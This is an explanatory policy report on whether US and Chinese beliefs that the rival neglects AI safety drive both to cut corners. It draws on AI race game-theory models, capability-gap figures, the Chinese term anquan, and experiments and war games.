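# Does believing a rival is careless about AI safety lead the United States and China to cut corners themselves?

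## What is the argument, and what has to be true for it to work?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. Both governments say these models could do serious harm, but they also treat AI as central to the competition between them. Many people worry that this competition leads each side to take risks it would otherwise avoid, because it believes the other is already taking them.

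The plainest recent version of the worry comes from Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, writes that leaders with no information about the other side's testing or guardrails will "assume the worst", namely that the rival is "sacrificing any action on safety in a reckless race". The argument heard in both capitals carries on from there. As a chain, with A and B standing for either country, it runs like this:

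1. A sees little of B's safety work.
2. A concludes that B does little of it.
3. A fears losing to a careless B.
4. A relaxes its own standards to move faster.
5. B notices, concludes that A is careless, and relaxes its standards too.

By the end both sides are careless, and A's guess that B was careless has come true even if it was wrong when A made it. If B was cutting corners from the start for its own reasons, A's response may still be a mistake, but A's fear did not cause B's carelessness.

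### The security dilemma

The argument resembles the security dilemma in international relations. One state arms to feel safer, its neighbour cannot tell whether the arms are for defence or attack and arms in reply, and both end up less secure. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950, and the historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament around the same time. The political scientist Robert Jervis later worked out that the dilemma is worst when offensive weapons look like defensive ones and attacking is easier than defending.

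In that story A can see B's weapons and misreads what they are for. In the AI version A misreads how much care B takes, which is harder to see than a missile because a test inside a company leaves no trace abroad unless someone publishes it. Unlike B's tanks, which threaten A directly, a test that B skips threatens A only if the untested system does damage across the border or the time saved puts B ahead.

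The older dilemma also exists in AI. Tech Policy Press reports that American officials suspected that entities in China could use advanced American models against critical US infrastructure, and that China's leaders have the same fear about American use of those models. Both fears are about models being used as weapons, so they would remain even if both countries tested everything perfectly.

### Who is racing, and how close they are

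Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a list of leading models. The main American developers on it are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and the main Chinese ones are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Chinese companies typically publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. The leading American companies mostly sell access and keep the weights private.

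On the latest count, the gap is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with public weights, scored 337, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. An American model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until the next release. Raschka counts only models the public can use, so the gap between the laboratories' best internal systems could be larger or smaller.

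Other measures range from near parity to a wide gap. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index, put the performance gap between the top models at 2.7%. Even on a single index, the gap can change within weeks. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Kimi scored 55 in October on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

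The gap has been widest in hacking. In July, a joint British and American government test gave the earlier Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One benchmark in the test measured whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). Kimi's score is probably out of date, since *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes security work as a strength of the newer K3.1 Pro.

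Officials can cite accurate figures to argue either that the rival is close behind or that their own country is well ahead.

### What counts as safety, and as cutting corners

English speakers use "AI safety" for several worries. Misuse means that a person uses a model to help cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. Content harms come from what a model writes or shows, such as fraud, faked images and, in China, speech that the state forbids.

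Chinese adds a complication because one word, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security", including the security of Communist Party rule. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that in September 2026 China's minister of state security listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. The English version of a pledge by Chinese organisations on testing AI models promised "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of Carnegie took the pledge as a sign that leading developers in the two countries agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. The China Media Project (2025), which studies the Party's language and media, welcomed the search for common ground but warned against losing sight of how differently China views AI and its strategic importance.

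The Taiwanese columnist 周 (2026), in *解碼中國》美中AI安全合作？*, draws a much sharper distinction, saying that Americans who discuss AI safety mean runaway models, misbehaving agents, cyberattacks and biological threats, while Beijing means political and national security. This overstates the difference. Chinese rules did begin with control of online information, but Sheehan points out that regulators have since applied the same regulatory tools to companion chatbots and to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

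Because *anquan* has a double meaning, an American who takes every *anquan* rule for censorship will miss real safety work and judge China more careless than it is. Treating every such rule as safety work would make China look more careful than it is, since a model can pass a strict test of political content and still help someone build malware.

Cutting corners means skipping, shortening or weakening a safety measure to move faster. A company can rush a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help with serious harm or escape human control. The company can also weaken its safety framework, the published policy that ties test results to safeguards, or disclose less. A government can delay, narrow or repeal a legal duty.

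Strict government rules don't necessarily come with careful company practice. The China Media Project asks why China, which has many AI regulations, trails the United States, which has hardly any, on something as basic as protecting models against misuse. So the "A" in the chain might be a ministry or a laboratory, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

Choosing not to slow down does not count as cutting corners either. Since the summer of 2026, American AI executives have called for pacing, which means holding back capability gains so that safety work can keep up. A government that rejects pacing may be unwise, but rejecting it does not in itself weaken any test or safeguard.

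### Three beliefs that sound alike

"We can't hold back, because of China" can express quite different beliefs, and the chain depends on only one of them directly.

The carelessness belief is that the rival spends little on making its AI safe. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Brian Tse argues against the American version, which he summarizes as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety research group, says this reasoning pervades US policy and technology circles.

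The position belief is that the rival is close behind, level or ahead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, expressed it in September 2026 when he said that America would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium on AI development, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in China's state-run *Global Times*. Supporters of restraint can hold the same belief. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing that month but added that America's ability to slow down "will be limited by the lead" its companies have, according to *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026). Neither statement depends on how careful Chinese developers are. On the Chinese side, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* that AI policy has moved in cycles with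 the country's view of its own technological standing.

The reciprocity belief is about whether the rival would match restraint. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson reports often hearing that America must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. That reasoning doesn't depend on China being careless. A country could test every model thoroughly and still refuse to slow down on a rival's terms. Beijing seemed to do something like this in September 2026, when, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), it rejected Amodei's plan while releasing its own updated framework for AI risks.

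Much of the Chinese reaction to Amodei expressed a different belief, a suspicion about motive. Sheehan and Zhuang found that official criticism focused overwhelmingly on how Americans talk about China, with state media reading the essay as a plan for containment, and that many sceptics outside government also questioned Amodei's reasons. A column in the Jewish World Review describes the task as persuading Chinese officials that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back. Anyone who believes that it is will not match American restraint, so the suspicion strengthens the reciprocity belief. But suspecting American motives is very different from thinking that American laboratories are careless, which the last link of the chain requires.

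Since speakers bundle these beliefs together, what they say rarely settles which one moves them. What they respond to is better evidence.

| Belief | News that should move its holder | A case that would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rival's tests, safeguards and safety lapses | Standards shift after a disclosure or an accident, while the capability gap stays the same |
| Position | The rival's new models, chips and benchmark scores | Standards loosen when a rival model closes the gap, however well its makers tested it |
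| Reciprocity | The rival's response to pauses, pledges and offers of inspection | Standards hold once the rival agrees to match them, with no change in its rank or record |

These beliefs call for different remedies. Better information about the rival's testing would help with the belief that the rival is careless but do little about the others. Sheehan's proposal of "AI safety in parallel" tries to remove the need for reciprocity. As Brookings explains it, neither side would make its safety measures conditional on the other's.

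It is also possible that the stated belief has no effect on behavior. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats the race as a story that serves particular interests in Washington. If a company opposed a safety rule before anyone mentioned China and later cites China against it, its opposition is not evidence of how fear of a rival affects safety decisions.

### Where the chain can break

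The first link assumes that A cannot see B's safety work, but A may not have looked. Thompson describes intelligent people around the AI industry who say "I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defend a strategy that depends on claims about China. Publishing more information would not reach people who ignore what is already public.

A careless rival is frightening only if it also seems close enough to win, since a reckless competitor two years behind is a hazard but unlikely to win. Losing must also look very bad. Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described defeat in AI as final, because a Chinese superintelligence could disable American cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan doubts this, and says that specialists in nuclear security have a hard time accepting it. If they are right, the fear of losing to a careless rival is larger than it should be, whether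 or not Chinese testing is careless.

The belief also has to change what A does. Sheehan says the two countries face something like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, A would cut corners even if it thought B was careful, so its belief about B would make no difference. The argument therefore requires A to be willing to keep its standards up as long as it thinks B is doing the same.

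Believing that a rival is careful can also lower standards. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another Washington think tank, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They think the Americans are handling the hard problems of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and security, and that they can use the results. A laboratory that reasons this way underinvests in safety because it trusts its rival's work, and evidence of American diligence would make it more relaxed about safety.

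Finally, a country may neglect a risk because it doubts the risk is real. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes Beijing as relying on strict state control, and suggests it might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. Officials who think that would work have little reason to pay for research on loss of control, however careful or careless they believe the United States to be.

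## When would a careless rival make cutting corners the best reply?

Whether a careless rival is a good reason to cut corners depends on how much cutting corners speeds up development, how dangerous it is, and how bad it would be if the rival won. Economists and philosophers have put these quantities into simple models of a race. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

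### A race with one winner

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's system matters. It works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

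A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reused the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and explain that at e = 0.4 a rival's win is 40% as bad to a team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They do this three times, under different assumptions about what the teams know.

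In the first case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a win by an equally safe rival. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of all cases when there are n teams. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that value is above 1, every team takes full precautions.

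In the second case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams have the most reason to skimp on safety. A team's safety level is c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. The most capable team still wins, so the danger is high only when even the best team is weak.

In the third case every team has full information, and the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its payoff would then be just below s − Δ too. Staying out gives it (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The runner-up stays out as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader picks s = Δ/e. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

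Surprisingly, the race is always safest when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give a disaster risk of zero in that case, 33% when each team knows its own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public. At e = 0.5, the risks are zero, 19% and 23%. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when e and μ are both low.

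A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race can only guess what a shortcut will gain it, and on average it gains little. A leader who can see a rival close behind knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay in front. A team that knows it is weak has a similar reason to gamble, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led real players to do so.

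This result concerns knowledge of capability, so it bears on the position belief. It does not show that learning about a rival's testing or safeguards would be harmful, because the teams in the model can work out what the others will choose and don't need that information.

The model also has no careless type of team. All the teams have the same preferences and follow the same rule, and competition leads them to low safety. A team therefore can't mistakenly believe that its rival is reckless by nature. The argument heard in Washington and Beijing starts from that belief, and its effects are easier to see in a smaller game where each side can be unsure how careful the other is.

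### When beliefs about the rival decide the matter

This example uses invented numbers. A and B each choose to be careful or hasty. Winning safely is worth 100, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by the rival is worth v, which for now is 20. If both are careful or both are hasty, each wins half the time. A hasty side beats a careful one 70% of the time. The chance of disaster is 5% if the winner was careful and 30% if it was hasty.

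If A is hasty and B is careful, A wins 70% of the time and avoids disaster in 70% of those wins, which contributes 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49. B wins the other 30% of the time and avoids disaster in 95% of those wins, which contributes 0.3 × 0.95 × 20 = 5.7. The total is 54.7. The rest of the table is calculated the same way.

| A's payoff at v = 20 | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 57 | 38.3 |
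| A is hasty | 54.7 | 42 |

A does best by matching B. Care is better by 2.3 points if B is careful, and haste is better by 3.7 points if B is hasty. Haste is therefore A's better choice when A thinks the chance that B is hasty exceeds 2.3 ÷ (2.3 + 3.7), or about 38%.

Here, as critics fear, believing that a rival is careless can make it so. Suppose B is careful and A thinks there is a 20% chance that B will be hasty. A stays careful. Then a rumour raises A's estimate to 50%, and A becomes hasty. B sees this and becomes hasty too, so each side ends up with 42 instead of the 57 it could have had.

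Whether any of this can happen depends on v. In the earlier model, v is 100 × (1 − e), where e is enmity, so v = 20 means an enmity of 0.8.

| Value of the rival's safe win | Enmity | A's best choice | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 8 | Above about 0.92 | Haste, whatever B does | Prisoner's dilemma |
| About 8 to 46 | About 0.54 to 0.92 | Whatever A expects B to do | Stag hunt |
| Above about 46 | Below about 0.54 | Care, whatever B does | Neither |

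At v = 0 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better with haste than with care whether B is careful (49 versus 47.5) or hasty (35 versus 28.5), but each side gets only 35 if both are hasty, compared with 47.5 if both are careful.

The middle range is a stag hunt, a game named for hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each chase a hare instead if they doubt the others. If both sides are careful, neither has a reason to change, and the same is true if both are hasty, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. The point at which A switches to haste also depends on enmity. At v = 10, a 7% chance that B is hasty is enough, while at v = 40 A would need to be 87% sure.

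People often defend racing by saying that if we don't build it, they will. That is true in both games, but a side in a stag hunt would stop if it trusted the other to stop. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers use sliders to enter their own estimates, including the chance of doom. These estimates matter a great deal. In the example above, care would be better whatever B did if haste won 60% of races against a careful rival, but haste would be better whatever B did if it won 80%. The best choice therefore depends heavily on how much safety rules slow development, which the section on American rules discusses.

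Enmity can also be very high, or the parties can talk as if it were. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated losing as worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who think this way about AI are close to the top row of the table, and their beliefs about Chinese testing won't change what they do. If they think a rival's victory is worse than a disaster, the model doesn't cover them, because Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmities above 1.

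Enmity can change. Bova and colleagues consider a windfall clause, under which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The loser then minds losing less, because some of the prize goes to causes it also values. Suppose enmity is 0.8, the winner gives away half the prize, and each side regards those donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. Their formula then gives an effective enmity of 0.5, which in the example is low enough that being careful is the best choice whatever the rival does. Governments would have to find something comparable to share, and each would have to trust the winner to hand it over.

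### Races with many steps

In both of these games each side chooses once, but the argument about China and America concerns how one side reacts to the other over time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a team either spends resources on safety or skips it and moves faster by a factor s (here a speed, not a safety level). Each round brings a small reward, and the first team to finish gets a large prize. A team that skips safety may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, and it may also be caught. Players in a population then copy whichever strategies do well.

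One of those strategies, which is very close to the last link in the argument, plays safe in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. The other two are to always play safe and to always play unsafe.

When the race is short, so that the final prize dwarfs the rewards along the way, the outcome depends on the speed gain and on the probability of a setback. Take a speed gain of 1.5:

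- Above a setback probability of about 78%, safe play spreads by itself.
- Between about 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off playing safe, but unsafe play takes over.
- Below about 33%, unsafe play takes over and also gives the players the higher average payoff.

Adding the copying strategy doesn't move these boundaries. In a short race, retaliation comes too late to matter because the unsafe player has nearly finished. In a long race, the rewards along the way matter more, and safe and copying players do well against unsafe ones unless setbacks and detection are both unlikely. Copying works better than always playing safe when detection is weak.

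Whether a race is short depends partly on what the racers believe. A racer who thinks that superintelligence is two years away and that the first to build it will dominate is playing the short game, and can't expect much from a promise to match the other side's behaviour. The finding that unsafe play is sometimes best for everyone needs more caution, because the model counts only the racers' payoffs, not harm to bystanders.

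Competitors also have limited resources, which firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divide between speed and safety. In their model, splitting an industry into more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk that artificial general intelligence, if it arrives, leads to doom. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings the arrival date forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the critical size the market is. By that logic, a government that restricts a rival's chips will slow the race but not necessarily make it safer.

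### A rival who never stops

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest in this literature to modeling a mistaken belief about a rival. In its model, two firms push their technology forward, which raises the chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Either can stop for good at any time and keep earning from what it has built, and the danger ends once both have stopped. Each firm knows that it is rational but suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops.

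Fudenberg and Koh study conditions in which each firm would like to stop if the other did. The result depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

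This self-fulfilling argument shows that mistaken fear can be enough to ruin two sensible competitors. But the fear is that the rival won't stop when the other side does, which is the reciprocity belief. In this argument, a firm that thought its rival's testing was sloppy but trusted it to stop would have no reason to race.

Better monitoring has mixed effects in the same model. If a firm's decision to stop takes too long to become visible, racing forever can be an equilibrium even between firms that trust each other. At intermediate trust, though, slightly faster detection can make things worse, while much faster detection helps, because each firm becomes tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

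In Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down, pause and start again instead of only stopping. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond that threshold.

Here too there are three outcomes. Let g be the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the hazard rate, a single number summarising the danger from racing, is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Above (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, much as in the stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.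 At a hazard rate of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced. But a slight leader that slows down alone earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it goes on racing.

Laboratories have models that the public hasn't seen, and Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product. A firm that secretly speeds up during that delay builds a lead that its rival can't undo. Pacing survives any delay if the danger is high, survives only a short enough delay if the danger is in the middle range, and can't be sustained at all if the danger is low. They suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

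This result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing about a rival's capability was harmful, because the teams in their model move only once. A team learns how hard it has to press but can't respond to what the other team does. When there are many moves, a side that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response keeps both sides slow. Competition between the United States and China has many moves, so the later result fits it better, though it requires that each side could speed up again in time.

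Fudenberg and Koh mention two earlier models relevant to international races. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a race to deploy a risky technology where competitors can learn more by waiting. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how investment in safety changes when competitors are unsure of one another's capabilities, which is more realistic than assuming they know everything or nothing about them.

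### How much of the race is fear of losing

A laboratory may go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals and because it bears only part of the danger it creates. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two reasons, which he calls the contest and the hazard externality.

In his model, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A disaster at any laboratory destroys all of them. If they compete, each uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that suits them jointly, each uses 0.06%, and they finish in 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

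If the prize no longer rewarded speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. That is 91% of the reduction from both removing this contest and making each laboratory count all the danger from its own research. If laboratories had to count all that danger but the contest remained, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then provide the other 39% of the reduction. The contest's share averages 65% over the two orders. The contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects, so neither alone produces a race this fast.

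Restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% share, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, reduces the risk only to 53.6%, because the laboratories offset part of the extra safety by racing faster.

These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose the 50% he started with. With a 25% risk at full speed, the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%. The model also describes competing companies, and the prize for countries could be larger or different.

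Gan's laboratories and Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose how fast to go, but they cannot skip a test. Armstrong, Han and Bueno de Mesquita and their co-authors model corner-cutting directly. A government could learn from Gan that a race is dangerous without learning whether its rival's haste is a reason to weaken its own rules.

### Does a careless rival call for more care?

One objection is that if a careless rival has made the world more dangerous, the other side should be more careful, because its own haste would add to a danger that both share. Swoboda's *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety both alone and with others.

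In the invented example the objection fails, because A's haste adds less danger when B is hasty too. It raises the overall risk of disaster from 5% to 22.5% if B is careful, but only from 22.5% to 30% if B is hasty. The increase is smaller in the second case because B, which is then equally dangerous, would otherwise have won some of the races that A now wins.

That result depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If both sides finish their systems and either system can cause one, with the same 5% and 30% risks, care has a higher expected payoff than haste against a careful rival, at 54.2 to 50.5. Against a hasty rival the two are almost equal, with haste ahead by 29.4 to 29.3. A would have to be about 96% sure that B was hasty for haste to be the better choice.

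The objection is right that a shared hazard greatly strengthens the case for care. But a careless rival does not strengthen it further, since care still has less of an advantage against a hasty B than against a careful one. The same is true in Gan's model. The danger a rival adds shrinks a laboratory's prospects by the same proportion whatever the laboratory does, so it has no effect on the choice, which leaves only the prize. When competitors are roughly level, one will follow another's change of pace if the prize is large enough compared with the rest of what they have at stake. With three or more competitors and a small prize, they ease off when a rival speeds up. With only two, any prize makes them follow, which is discouraging for a contest between two countries.

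The objection succeeds when haste is dangerous enough. In the original example, if the risk from a hasty winner were 40% instead of 30%, care would be the better reply even to a hasty rival, by 36.9 to 36. Fudenberg and Koh's upper boundary is the same idea, since constant racing is no longer an equilibrium beyond it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite lesson from the danger. He argued in 2024 that America should race to build a lead and then spend part of it on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this some support, because when capabilities are public, a leader with a bigger margin takes more precautions. But the model assigns capability at random, so it leaves out what a country gives up to gain the lead and how its rival reacts to the attempt. Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan also assumes China would not start a preventive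 war and Washington would use its lead for safety.

The two sides may also disagree about the risk. If A thinks a hasty win carries a 10% chance of disaster, haste is better for A whatever B does, by 68.7 to 57 against a careful rival and by 54 to 41.1 against a hasty one. A government that expects it could switch off a dangerous system would reason this way until it saw evidence of the danger.

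## Do people and governments in fact behave this way?

The models show when a calculating competitor would respond to a rival's haste by rushing too. Real people may be more trusting than that competitor, or more easily frightened. An online experiment from July 2026 comes closest to testing how they respond. In two Cold War cases, governments reportedly acted on false beliefs about a rival.

### A race played for money

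In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited volunteers online and paired them as companies racing for "technological supremacy". Han had also worked on the many-round model in which some players copy their opponent's last move.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points. If both players chose Unsafe, they earned 2 points each, and if both chose Safe, they earned 1 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had moved furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

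Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each over an average game of nine rounds. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61.2 points each in the 10% group, but only 27.2 in the 60% group and 6.8 in the 90% group. So in the two riskier groups, both players would do better if both always chose Safe. But a player whose rival always chose Safe would win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once. Even in the 90% group, that would raise the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

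Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions. They expected safer play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. Instead, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choices among gambles did not predict how often they did so. After seeing these results, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, who chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

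The findings that bear on the argument about China and America come from an unplanned analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so (coefficient 0.64, or 0.61 after allowing for the player's own first move). A player who had just played Safe in a level race, and was otherwise equally likely to choose either option, would choose Unsafe about 65% of the time after a rival did. The effect was weaker in the preregistered type of model, which gives each pair its own baseline. There the coefficient was 0.28 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

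The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). In a simpler version of the model, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

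Even so, the experiment gives some support to the idea that a rival's haste leads a player to hurry too. Each time a rival played Unsafe, the player learned that the rival was taking risks and had gained half a step. The analysis controls for the players' positions, so people seem to have reacted to the risk-taking as well as to the distance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading this as cause and effect, because each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

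The experiment cannot test the earlier links. Players saw their rival's move, position and accumulated risk after every round, so nobody could mistake a careful rival for a careless one. The researchers asked players afterwards whether they had expected their rival to choose Safe or Unsafe, but are leaving the written answers out of the public data.

Each player's risk-taking also endangered only that player, so a reckless rival could win but could not harm anyone else. People might copy a reckless rival less often if its recklessness threatened them too. The players were individuals, 44% of them from South Africa, competing for a few pounds. Officials with a security service and a parliament to answer to may behave differently.

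### Surveys and war games

No published survey experiment or war game appears to have varied what people learn about a rival's AI safety effort and then measured what they would do about their own. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by telling half of a group of officials that Chinese laboratories test thoroughly, telling the other half that they do not, and asking both groups what testing they would require at home.

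GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the survey closest to this question, a 2019 test of messages about an arms race. Some Americans read a short article urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. Everyone then rated two proposals, one to invest more in military AI and one to cooperate with China even if America lost some of its advantage. Only the warning that quoted Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%.

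Support for the two proposals was almost unrelated, so many people wanted both. Later polls look similar. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that Americans care strongly about keeping the lead over China. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters had to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if that meant giving up the lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries in which people compared invented regulatory proposals. People in both the United States and China preferred the proposals that put safety ahead of innovation. If governments loosen rules out of fear of a rival, they are probably not doing it because the public demands it.

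The war game in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) used players more like the people who would make these decisions. Its 214 players, who had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The designers varied the accuracy of an American AI weapon, the training of its crew, and whether China wanted to escalate or keep things as they were. They did not vary how carefully China built its AI.

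Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race, between 2020 and 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Companies divide their research effort between capability and safety, teams can keep projects secret, and a dice roll determines whether the most advanced system turns out to be safe.

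In these games, companies told governments that safety was important and then neglected it until the end, when they rushed it. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to release the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity broke the agreement. Rendall and colleagues suggest that real officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival.

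But the players portrayed China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States, and the companies as less responsible than either government. So competition was enough to make the companies cut corners, without any belief that China was careless.

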